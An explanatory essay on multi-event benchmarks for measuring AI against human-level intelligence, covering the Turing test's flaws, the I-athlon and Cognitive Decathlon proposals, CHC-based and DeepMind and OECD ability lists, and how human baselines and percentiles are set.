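# Measuring AI against human-level intelligence with a shared set of tests

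## From the Turing test to a set of events

A benchmark is a standard test that different systems take under the same conditions, so that people can compare the results. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have benchmarks for many skills, such as translating sentences or recognising objects in photographs. You can infer little about a system's other skills from a high score on one benchmark.

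A multi-event benchmark is meant to deal with that. One AI system takes a set of tests of different abilities, and researchers report the results together. Each test is an event, like the long jump in a decathlon. The researchers want to judge how far AI has come toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the range of cognitive tasks. For that they also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tests. Similarly, a teacher can say that a child reads well for a nine-year-old only because someone has tested many nine-year-olds.

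In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) of IBM proposed the fullest plan for such a benchmark, a series of events modeled on the Olympic decathlon. They meant it to replace the Turing test, and most of its design responds to complaints about that test.

### The Turing test and its drawbacks

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a test in which a human judge exchanges written messages with an unseen partner, and a machine passes if the judge takes it for a person. Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon* compares this to the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two people make the same claim about themselves and a questioner must work out which one is lying. In Turing's version, a computer replaces one of the two people. He intended the test as a philosophical inquiry into whether machines can think, but others later turned it into contests.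 In the best-known one, the Loebner Prize, judges chat by text for less than 30 minutes and then say whether their partner was a person or a program (Jia You, *Science*, 2015).

In June 2014 the organisers of a similar contest, run by the University of Reading, declared that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with limited English, which gave it an excuse for almost any bad answer. Marcus (2017), in *Am I Human?*, reprints part of a conversation between the program and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Asked how many legs a camel has, the program replied "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject, and it gave the same answer for an ant.

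Turing is only partly to blame for this. The organisers chose the five-minute limit, and Marcus thinks longer interviews would soon have exposed the program. But he also points out that a machine asked whether it has feelings has to lie to win, however long the interview lasts.

Adams and colleagues put this need for deception at the head of their list of drawbacks, because fooling people seems to them a distraction from building intelligence. They note that one could repair it by rewarding rational behaviour in place of humanlike behaviour. Their other complaints would survive the repair:

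- The test covers only language, and leaves out vision, planning and much else that people do with their intelligence.
- It is expensive. People have to prepare, conduct and judge every session, and no human judge can keep up with a system that works much faster than a person.
- The verdict is subjective. Judges bring their own biases, so the outcome can change from one panel to the next.
- It gives no measure of partial progress. In a free conversation nobody knows how much a witty reply should weigh against a failed sum.

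The worst of these problems for a research field is probably that the Turing test doesn't measure partial progress. If a team's program fails the test this year and again next year, the team has learned almost nothing about whether its work in between helped.

### The design of the I-athlon

Adams and colleagues set seven aims for a better test. It should reward rational behaviour and exercise several dimensions of intelligence, in various combinations. It should take little human labour to write and mark, and the marking should be as objective as possible. It should measure partial progress. A system engineered for one narrow task should have difficulty doing well. Finally, the test should leave as little room as possible for gaming, which means scoring well through a trick without having the ability being tested.

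From these aims they drew five principles for constructing events:

1. Each event should test a small number of dimensions, but preferably more than one.
2. All events should share one simple scale of proficiency, with four human levels and a fifth above them.
3. Software should generate the tests, with no significant human help.
4. Software should also mark them, by clear and consistent criteria.
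5. The scoring should reward proficiency across many events over brilliance in one.

If every event tested exactly one ability, a team could write a separate narrow program for each event and add a switch that sends each test to the right program. The combined system might earn a high total score without having general intelligence. Events that mix abilities, as the first principle requires, make this harder but do not rule it out. Nearly everyone who had designed such a test before had the same worry.

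The paper lists about twenty candidate events, from understanding images to planning and imagination, and describes the list as provisional. In a planning event, for example, a system might have to stack virtual blocks to a given height using as few as possible.

The I-athlon's events fit together much like those of a decathlon. A decathlete competes in ten events over two days and may well win none of them, but is ranked on the combined score. The I-athlon would likewise use the overall total to decide which system is the best all-rounder, but a specialist system could also enter only the event it is good at and get credit for winning it. The analogy is slightly off, since real decathletes compete only against other decathletes. With specialists and generalists in the same events, the I-athlon would be more like an open athletics meeting with an extra prize for the best all-round performance.

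### Earlier decathlons

The idea predates 2016. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, a 2008 conference paper, Simpson and Twardy trace it to a researcher named Vere in the early 1990s. They quote a passage describing a "Cognitive Decathlon" in which a system earns a cumulative score over many cognitive events. The system would compete against other well-rounded systems, so it would not have to beat narrow programs at their specialties. Part of Vere's aim was to create "a sociological environment in which work on integrated cognitive systems can prosper", at a time when most of the rewards in AI went to specialised programs.

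DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, came closest to building such a test. By 2005 it was looking for a "Cognitive Grand Challenge" to match its successful race for driverless vehicles, and it had commissioned MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to explain why earlier proposals had failed. MITRE concluded, in Simpson and Twardy's summary, that a good challenge needs a simple measure and has to break down into parts, so that builders can learn from a failure what is wrong. Tricks and brute computing power should not be enough to solve it. It also has to be ambitious but realistic, and interesting to the public as well as to researchers.

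DARPA then paid for a full test specification as part of a programme on Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). The programme's goal was an artificial agent, in a robot body or a realistic virtual world, that could learn and take instruction as a human does. The psychologist Shane Mueller and his colleagues wrote the tests. Mueller, in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, also from 2008, describes what they came up with. The human standard was modest: a two-year-old child. Despite the name, their Cognitive Decathlon had more than ten tasks (Simpson and Twardy count 23), which fell into six groups:

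- vision, such as deciding whether two objects are the same when one of them is turned around
- search and navigation, such as finding a red light in a room full of obstacles
- manual control, such as copying an instructor's hand movements
- learning and remembering knowledge, such as recalling which objects appeared in which room
- language, such as learning a new noun from a few examples
- simple movements of the eyes and hands

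Psychologists had already studied most of these tasks in people, so the testers would know what human performance looked like. The decathlon was also meant to prepare agents for BICA's separate set of complex challenge scenarios by testing the component skills they would need. Further checks would establish whether the agent's software resembled a brain. Mueller and his colleagues wanted one flexible system to do everything and, like the IBM researchers, objected to a bundle of special-purpose programs.

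At first Mueller's agents only had to be competent, but later they would also have had to show some of the patterns found in human results, such as how long people take to search and which places they needlessly check twice. That requirement makes sense if you are trying to build something organised like a brain. The I-athlon differs in that it gives no credit for human weaknesses.

DARPA funded only the design phase of BICA, and no agent ever took the test. Mueller (2010) writes in a short blog post, *The Cognitive Decathlon*, that the program was cancelled, "sadly (and perhaps inevitably)", before his team could implement the specification. He made many of the tasks available in PEBL (the Psychology Experiment Building Language), software for running psychological experiments.

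Simpson and Twardy liked the plan but thought it missed important abilities. They used a program by Sanghi and Dowe to show what can happen when a test is too narrow. The program was only 960 lines long and reached average human scores on several IQ tests, although it did badly on some others. Its points came from arithmetic, logic and patterns, and hardly anyone would call it as intelligent as an average person. Simpson and Twardy blamed the particular IQ tests and still thought it was sound to test machines with a battery of human tests, provided the battery covered a wide enough range of abilities.

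A larger group took up the question in October 2009 at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, after two meetings on how to evaluate human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. Twelve researchers published the resulting roadmap as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012). Its first author, Sam Adams, is also the first author of the I-athlon. The group held that, apart from the technical problems, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

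They based their map on the psychology of child development, with birth at one end and adult intelligence at the other, and placed seven scenarios on it as milestones. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen. In another, it works through a primary school's reading curriculum. A third, the Wozniak test, is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot must knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the equipment, and make the coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

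The roadmap calls the switch problem the "big switch statement", after a programming construct that selects one of several pieces of code. It admits that any long list of tasks invites this solution. It therefore proposes broad families of tasks, many of which require learning, so that even the separate programs behind the switch would have to be capable learners. This seems only a partial answer. It makes the trick harder, but how much harder depends on how broad the families are.

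The 2012 group also insisted that they were drawing a map, not announcing a contest. They would have welcomed a contest but doubted any successful one could cover the whole map. Its organisers would have to decide which tasks matter most or come first, which would give researchers with a different approach less reason to take part. Four years later, Adams and his IBM colleagues proposed a contest with a shared platform that newcomers could join at any time.

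### The successor tests of 2015 to 2017

The fuss over Eugene Goostman drew attention to the idea. Soon afterwards Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote that the field should replace the Turing test with a comprehension test, in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, offered to help him develop the test, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso joined them. They first looked for one new test but soon decided that they needed several. In January 2015 about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, and agreed on a competition with multiple events.

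The most developed proposal was the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after the AI pioneer Terry Winograd, which uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", readers know that "it" is the trophy, but grammar alone does not show this. Another proposal was to give machines the standardised tests that schoolchildren take. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wanted machines to tell the story behind a picture, such as that a coffee mug is half empty because someone has drunk from it. Charles Ortiz of the speech-recognition company Nuance suggested a construction challenge, soon nicknamed the IKEA challenge, in which a robot assembles something from parts. Barbara Grosz of Harvard proposed a test of teamwork with people.

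In *Beyond the Turing Test*, an introduction to a special issue of *AI Magazine*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) called the planned competition the Turing Championships. The I-athlon was one of more than a dozen proposals in that issue. Unlike most of the others, which described a single event, it was a method for building a set of events.

The organisers hoped to cut the proposals to three to five competitions and hold trials by early 2016. "If we don't move fast, it won't happen," Veloso told Jia You. One event, the Winograd challenge, did take place in 2016. Four systems attempted 60 questions, and the best got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing and far below the 90 percent that the researchers regarded as a pass. The result predates today's language models by years.

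No published account indicates that anyone ever held an I-athlon. In March 2017 a guide by John Pavlus, printed with Marcus's article, still listed it among the tests researchers were developing. A small trial may have taken place and left little trace, but the I-athlon has no known results, and its value lies in its design. The decathlon for BICA ended in much the same way, so two of the most detailed plans for a multi-event benchmark have no known contestants.

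### Four more terms

Anyone who does run such a benchmark today meets some problems for which the field has settled names.

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It determines the model's instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. A student would get different marks on the same exam with only a pencil than with a calculator, a textbook and three tries. Likewise, a model's score depends on both the model and the harness, so scores from different harnesses may not be comparable.

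Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Like a pupil who saw the exam paper in advance, a contaminated model may have the ability being tested, but its score can no longer prove it. Adams and colleagues did not use the word, but they guarded against something similar by ruling that nobody should reuse a specific test except to repeat or validate a result. The Winograd challenge is more exposed to contamination because good schemas are hard to write and in short supply.

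A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If every child in a class gets 20 out of 20 in spelling, the teacher knows that the class can spell those words, but she needs harder words to find out who spells best.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people optimise for it. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will soon start hanging up early, and the service will get worse. The Turing test contests are a fair example from AI. The number of judges fooled was supposed to indicate intelligence, but chatbot builders got better at dodging questions. A set of events offers some protection, since dodging questions does not help a robot assemble furniture. But a determined team can still train for each test, even if there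 are twenty.

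## Choosing which abilities to test

The choice of abilities matters because many people would take a high score on a set of tests for AGI as a sign of something close to the full range of human ability. If the designers forget to test an ability, a system can lack it completely and still get full marks. The decathlon can leave out swimming without misleading anyone, because nobody takes a decathlon medal as proof that the athlete can swim.

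Four published lists show how differently people have chosen which abilities to test. Adams and colleagues drew up one for the I-athlon. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten domains from a psychological theory of human intelligence. The OECD, which also runs the PISA tests for 15-year-olds, released nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties.

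### The I-athlon's candidate events

Adams and colleagues describe 21 candidate events, which fall roughly into six groups:

- perception: understanding images, diagrams, video and sound
- language and drawing: understanding language, generating text and speech, translating, and turning a described process into diagrams
- thinking: reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, planning, common-sense physics, and learning from documents
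- dealing with others: collaboration, competition, initiative, and interaction
- invention: creativity and imagination
- the body: a single event called embodiment

An illustration in the paper also shows emotion and theory of mind, which means working out what others believe and want. The paper doesn't describe an event for either.

In the event for generating language, a system describes something that isn't in words, such as a picture, well enough to distinguish it from several alternatives. If the alternatives all show cats, "a cat" is too vague. One version of the video event gives the system the frames of a film in random order and asks for the original order. Organisers can vary the difficulty by changing the size of the pieces or blurring the picture. In the embodiment event, a system carries out a task by controlling a body through its sensors and moving parts. It gets a bonus for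 coping when a sensor or limb stops working halfway through.

The social events are weaker. In the collaboration event, the system reads about several agents with different abilities and explains how they could reach a goal within limits of time, energy and cost. This is closer to scheduling work than to collaborating. The initiative event is closer to real collaboration because the system has to organise agents with their own goals and attitudes and keep the team together.

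Adams and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and they admit that its entries aren't all at the same level. Predicting what a character in a video will do next requires understanding images and probably some theory of mind. So a system with poor vision would lose points in several events, while one that couldn't translate would lose them mainly in one.

### Abilities found in human test scores

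Psychologists faced a similar problem with people long before anyone wanted to test machines. Their main tool is factor analysis, in which they give a large group of people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at jigsaw puzzles, but are no better than others at spelling. Psychologists would infer that rotation and jigsaws depend on a common ability, or factor, and that spelling depends on something else.

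Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, grew out of about a century of such studies. Carroll alone reviewed some 1,500 of them. The theory has general intelligence at the top, a layer of broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Each broad ability covers between 2 and 14 narrow ones. Simpson and Twardy, who recommended the theory to AI researchers in 2008, list ten broad abilities:

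- fluid intelligence: reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- crystallised intelligence: acquired knowledge
- quantitative knowledge, especially arithmetic
- reading and writing
- short-term memory, which holds things for a few seconds
- long-term storage and retrieval: how well someone stores and recalls information, whatever the information is
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed: how fast someone works with full attention over two or three minutes
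- reaction time, over seconds or less

Test designers who use the theory follow two rules. Each test should measure as few broad abilities as possible, ideally one, because otherwise it's unclear which ability a low score reflects. Each broad ability should also be tested in at least two ways. A person with a large vocabulary may know little else, so a vocabulary test alone is a poor measure of acquired knowledge.

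Simpson and Twardy used the theory as a checklist for the Cognitive Decathlon, a test of 23 tasks that Mueller and his colleagues wrote for DARPA. They labelled each task with the broad abilities they thought it measured, listing visual processing for 14 tasks and long-term memory for 11. They concluded that the decathlon needed more tests of five abilities: fluid intelligence, reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed, and reaction time.

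These gaps aren't equally wide. The decathlon's own labels show two tasks drawing on fluid intelligence and four on processing speed, but none testing reading, arithmetic or reaction time. Reading and arithmetic were missing because the human standard was a two-year-old child, so their absence would matter only if someone used the decathlon to measure progress toward adult intelligence.

To fill the gaps, Simpson and Twardy looked through a collection of computerised tests that the company NTI had developed for matching tests to the demands of particular jobs. One of them, the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, shows four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The person matches further cards to these four without being told the rule, and learns only whether each match was right. After six correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. It is a good test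 of whether someone can work out a rule and drop it when it stops working.

Other gaps were harder to fill. For arithmetic, they suggested word problems from standard intelligence tests and warned that plain sums could be trivial for a program. They considered fluid intelligence the hardest of the five to measure. They couldn't find a suitable test for noticing that a problem exists, a skill that matters a great deal to firefighters and other emergency workers.

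Simpson and Twardy note that CHC theory doesn't directly cover attention, bodily movement, causal understanding or timing. More generally, factor analysis of human test scores relies on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that almost everyone has to the same degree. For example, nearly every adult can tell a cup from a bowl in bad light, so no factor for this ability would appear in their scores, even though a machine might well lack it.

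Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless based their definition of AGI on CHC theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author. They define AGI as an AI that can do the whole range of mental work that a well-educated adult can, at least as well. Three of their ten domains concern memory: working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. The other seven are speed, visual processing, auditory processing, on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total score. They scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent.

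Hendrycks and colleagues merged the two kinds of speed in the list that Simpson and Twardy used, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. The split makes sense for machines because a language model can recall a huge amount from its training yet keep nothing from a conversation it had yesterday, and a single score for long-term memory would hide that problem. Under retrieval, they also test whether a system avoids hallucinating, or stating invented facts as if it remembered them.

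They chose narrow abilities because a system can sometimes get through a broad task by using a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a student with a poor memory may still pass an exam by working everything out from first principles, so only a test of memory itself would show the weakness.

### Lists with a wider scope

Burnell and colleagues also started from research on people, but drew on more than test scores. They used experiments, brain imaging, computer models of the mind, and studies of patients. This may be why attention, which Simpson and Twardy missed in CHC theory, has a place of its own in their list. Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks:

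- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text, movements or actions on a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a habitual response, and switching between tasks

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several building blocks at once.

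Learning and memory are hard to separate in practice, but Burnell and colleagues describe failures that involve only one of them. A system that recalls old facts perfectly but can't take in a correction has a learning failure, while one that takes in the correction but has lost it a week later has a memory failure. The researchers consider only what a system can do, so how it stores its memories doesn't matter.

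People take in text through their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives it directly, without having to make out letters. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception that people don't have. They expect an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

The OECD wanted to inform governments about jobs and education, so it chose abilities that matter at work. Its nine domains are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, vision, object manipulation, robotic intelligence, and a combined domain for knowledge, learning and memory. An OECD technical report also contains a draft indicator for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the public release.

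For each domain, the OECD's experts wrote a scale with five levels. Level 1 covers things that AI has long been able to do, and a system at level 5 could do everything that people can do in that domain. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the indicators, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The indicators are based on test results where these existed, and on expert judgement for much of social interaction and creativity, where there were none.

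The OECD experts put AI at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and the combined domain of knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 in the other five. These ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading language model, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the nine domains to compare AI's abilities with the demands of different occupations.

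Even with new ratings, these indicators would not be a multi-event benchmark, because each rating reflects the best AI of any kind in that domain, and no single system had all nine ratings. Planning programs with hand-written logic earned the level 2 in problem solving. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached level 3 in creativity, where language models were typically at level 2. The manipulation rating describes robot arms in factories.

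This is a problem for the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on every scale could serve as a mark of human-level general intelligence. Nine different systems might each reach level 5 on a different scale, and nobody knows how hard it would be to combine them into one system that could do the work of all nine.

### Where the lists disagree

The four lists agree fairly well on language, vision and reasoning. They differ most on bodily action, social ability and creativity.

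| List | Bodily action | Social ability | Creativity | Without a place of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-athlon, by Adams and colleagues | One event, embodiment | Four events, from collaboration to interaction | Two events, creativity and imagination | Memory, attention, metacognition, speed |
| CHC domains, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out, except for moving a pointer on a screen | Theory of mind, as part of reasoning | Only as fluency in producing ideas, under memory retrieval | Metacognition, motor skills, touch |
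| DeepMind faculties, by Burnell and colleagues | Motor control, as part of generation | A full faculty | Only through related abilities, such as flexible thinking | Speed, touch, smell |
| Capability Indicators, by the OECD | Two domains, manipulation and robotic intelligence | A full domain | A full domain | Hearing, attention, speed |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. This is reasonable up to a point, since a person doesn't become less intelligent after losing the use of their hands. But tidying a messy kitchen takes a lot of judgement about space, weight and what might break, and a system could get top marks in all ten domains without being tested for that judgement. If the organisers leave out physical abilities, they should probably say that they are measuring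 progress toward a mind that can do desk work.

The same system can score very differently on social ability depending on which list of abilities is used. Hendrycks and colleagues test little more than whether a system can answer questions about what other people think and feel. Burnell and colleagues add reading facial expressions and tone of voice, following social norms, cooperating and negotiating. They also include persuasion and deception, though they note that these abilities could be harmful.

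The OECD has the most demanding standard. It considers a body, a lasting identity, and a memory of past encounters necessary for full human social interaction. At level 4, a system should be able to attract a waiter's attention or judge when to interrupt a group. The experts gave GPT-4o a 2 partly because it had no body. A text-only system could therefore do well on the questions that Hendrycks and colleagues ask without getting near the top of the OECD's scale.

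Researchers disagree about whether creativity can be measured. Burnell and colleagues mention the common view that a creative product must be both new and good, but object that people will disagree about what is good, especially when nothing like it existed before. They would rather test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as coming up with many distinct ideas. The OECD rates AI on creativity, though it admits that researchers have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways and that no comprehensive benchmark for it exists. Without a creativity rating, a system that never has an original idea isn't directly penalized. But including one makes part of the result depend on the judges' taste, which was one of the complaints about the Turing test.

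A smaller dispute is whether speed counts as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains. Burnell and colleagues don't treat it as a faculty, but they think people should measure it everywhere, since a driverless car, for example, has to spot a hazard in time. A system's speed depends partly on its computer and network connection, and a faster chip doesn't give the system any new ability.

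### Testing abilities together or apart

After choosing the abilities, the organisers have to decide whether an event should test one or several. The I-athlon and DeepMind plans conflict on this.

Adams and colleagues want each event to combine a few abilities, to exclude what they call a switch system, a bundle of narrow programs with a switch to choose between them. They also suggest using the results of one event as the input for another, which should make the events harder for programs that can't work together.

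Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty, so that testers can find where a system is weak. They also want to test the whole system, including any tools and modules built into it. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testers would also learn little about the product people use by testing only the bare model. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the human brain has modules.

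Together, the two DeepMind rules would allow a system that switches between separate programs. It could handle isolated tasks one at a time, and neither rule would exclude it for being built this way.

In the I-athlon's video event, a system gets the frames of a film in random order and has to put them back in sequence. If the film shows someone making tea, the system must recognise the kettle and the cup, and know that people boil the water before they pour it. A switch system with one program for recognising objects and another for answering written questions would do badly, as Adams and colleagues intend, because neither program can do the job alone. But if a system that didn't rely on switching between separate programs got 40 percent of the films right, and most people got nearly all of them, its builders wouldn't know whether to improve its vision or its reasoning.

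Under DeepMind's rule, the testers would split the event into two tests. First they would show the system single frames and ask what is in them. Then they would give it written descriptions of the steps in random order and ask it to sort them. If it recognises half the objects and sorts 95 percent of the written steps, the builders know to work on its vision. But the switch system could now pass both tests without being able to put any film in order.

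A system might score 95 percent on separate tests of vision and reasoning but only 40 percent on a combined test using films, because it can't use what it sees when it reasons. Testers would need both kinds of test to find this out. So it seems best to have both, with the separate tests for diagnosis and the combined ones for the competition. DeepMind's plan already partly does this, since it includes problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several faculties.

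When the whole system is tested, its tools may also let it pass without using the ability in question. If the video files record when each frame was taken, a system with a tool that reads these times could sort every film without looking at it. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. They think organisers have to decide which tools to allow separately for each test. At the very least, the people in the human comparison should get the same tools as the machine.

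Mixed events don't fully solve the switch problem either. A team could connect its object recogniser to its text program, so that the text program receives and sorts descriptions of each frame. This combination is more than a simple switch, and it might do quite well on films about tea. It would be useless in the embodiment event, but the team could build another combination for that.

Simpson and Twardy, who like Burnell and colleagues preferred tests of a single ability, also worried about the switch problem. One of their suggestions was to interrupt the system. In NovaScan, a test from the NTI collection, one task replaces another on the screen at irregular intervals. The person has to remember what the hidden task requires while working on the visible one, and usually has to watch a dial too. Each task still tests mostly one ability, but the person also has to manage them together. This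 is tiring for people but may be less of a challenge for a computer, which can save its place in one task and return to it later.

Simpson and Twardy's idea of having testers explain each task to the agent at the time of the test looks more promising. They didn't want agents that already knew the tasks. A switch system can only choose among programs already written, so it would have no program for a truly new task. Following new instructions was a lot to ask of an agent in 2008, and they suspected that understanding the instructions might be harder than taking the test. Today's language models can follow written instructions for many tasks, which makes surprise events a much more practical defence against switch systems.

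### Whether abilities go together in machines

All four lists base their divisions of intelligence mostly on people, who resemble each other in ways that machines don't have to. People have similar brains, grow up among other people, and in most countries go to school. A pocket calculator, for example, is excellent at arithmetic but can't read. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for artificial systems, and they expect to find abilities in machines that people don't have.

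The published ratings contain a few hints that a machine's abilities can vary independently. The OECD's experts put both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, even though GPT-4o had a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO had a body and was much weaker at solving social problems. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 in mathematics (10 points out of 10, up from 4) and reasoning (7, up from 0), but no higher in memory retrieval or speed. Still, a comparison of two models from one company is weak evidence about machines in general.

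A better way to find out is to repeat the factor analysis with AI models in place of people. With the scores of many models on the same varied set of tests, researchers can calculate how much of the variance in those scores a single factor accounts for. If a model that beats another in translation nearly always beats it in planning and physics too, one factor will account for most of the variance. If the winner changes from test to test, researchers will need several factors.

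The result would affect how many events a benchmark needs. With ten separate abilities and at least two tests for each, as the designers of human tests recommend, the organisers need at least 20 events, which is close to the number on the I-athlon's list. If one factor explained, say, 80 percent of the variance, a handful of events would rank the models in much the same order as all 20. A research team with little money might then run only those few and use the full set occasionally.

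But one dominant factor in models' scores wouldn't show that they have a single general ability. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at many things at once, so the factor might mostly reflect how much computing power each developer could afford. The pattern could then disappear if someone built a different kind of system or trained a model intensively for one test. The choice of tests also limits the analysis, which can't reveal anything about bodily action if all the tests use text.

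A dominant factor also measures how models differ from each other, not how far they are from people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, one of the widest gaps between the two models and an educated adult. If every model in an analysis scored zero on a test, that test would add nothing to the variance, and an organiser looking for tests to cut might well start with it.

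## Setting the human standard

Before the organisers of a multi-event benchmark can collect a human baseline, they have to decide which people to test.

### From a raw score to a human level

Suppose one event has 40 questions about contracts, such as who has to pay if a delivery arrives late, and a machine answers 24 correctly. (These numbers are invented.) You can learn very little from that score alone, because the questions might be easy or hard.

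The organisers recruit two groups: 1,000 adults who resemble the general public in age, sex and schooling, and 100 lawyers who work with contracts. Everyone gets the same questions, instructions and time limit as the machine, and if the machine can search the internet, so can they. The machine's percentile for each group is the share of that group who scored lower than it did.

| Group (invented figures) | People tested | Median score out of 40 | People who scored below 24 | Machine's percentile |
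|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1,000 | 14 | 930 | 93rd |
| Contract lawyers | 100 | 33 | 4 | 4th |

The machine beats 93 percent of people, but 96 percent of the lawyers did at least as well as the machine. The first row helps answer whether AI covers the ordinary range of human ability, while the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to let it handle a company's contracts.

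The percentile depends on the spread of the scores as well as the median. If the lawyers' scores had run only from 30 to 36, with the same median of 33, the machine would have scored below all of them.

The organisers also have to say how sure they are of the results. A language model's answers vary partly by chance, so the machine might get 21 on one run and 27 on the next, and it needs to be tested more than once. The people tested are also only a sample. With 1,000 members of the public, the 93 percent is probably right to within about two points, but results from small groups are much less reliable. Suppose only ten lawyers had taken the test and all ten had beaten the machine. Even if a quarter of all contract lawyers were worse than the machine, a group of ten would all beat it about 6 percent of the time, so the organisers couldn't safely say that nearly every lawyer is better.

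### Levels and percentiles

Adams and colleagues let the designers of each I-athlon event decide which scores belong to the four human levels and which to the fifth, superhuman level. The designers would base these decisions on results from large numbers of people competing in the same event, probably through mobile apps. In some events the four human levels could correspond to age ranges, while in others they would run from beginner to expert.

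Apps are a cheap way to test thousands of people, but participants select themselves. Those who install a block-stacking game and keep playing are probably better at stacking blocks than the average adult, so the human levels would be too high. Adams and colleagues also suggest that people use a touchscreen and machines use a programming interface. A machine that can place a block at exact coordinates has an advantage over someone pushing it with a thumb, and that advantage has little to do with planning.

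Level five is defined as "an X-factor over human level four", but X is not given a value. If X were 2 and level four began at 30 objects recognised per minute, level five would begin at 60. This works when a score has no upper limit. But if an event is marked out of 100 and level four begins at 60, level five would begin at 120, above the maximum score, so its designers would need another rule.

DeepMind's three-stage protocol uses percentiles instead of levels. Burnell and colleagues would first test the system on many tasks for each of their ten faculties. Next, they would give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Finally, they would draw a cognitive profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

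The proposed sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. The aim is to include a wide range of people, but also to learn how a system would cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and only have in full as adults. The education requirement probably makes the standard somewhat stricter than "the average adult".

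Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half the sample, and say it should do well in many situations. But that half consists of different people for each faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed the usual bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

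By the same arithmetic, if a machine scored exactly at the median on all ten faculties, ten out of eleven people would still beat it on at least one. Passing the median on every faculty would therefore make a machine more evenly capable than most people, but it would not make it better than most people at everything they do.

A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no sample captures the full range of human ability. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person on every faculty, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile has a milder form of this problem, because only ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above it, and only one in a sample of 100.

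### The well-educated adult and the world population

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a well-educated adult rather than sampling actual people. Anyone can check by hand whether a system does the tasks they list, and a system that does them all gets 100 percent. GPT-5's 57 percent therefore means that it earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it outperformed 57 percent of people.

This is much cheaper than testing a thousand adults, and it avoids holding one mind to the standard of all humanity's combined knowledge. But nobody knows what a real well-educated adult would score. The sample questions include one on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and another on the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many people with degrees would miss both. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons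 with human performance.

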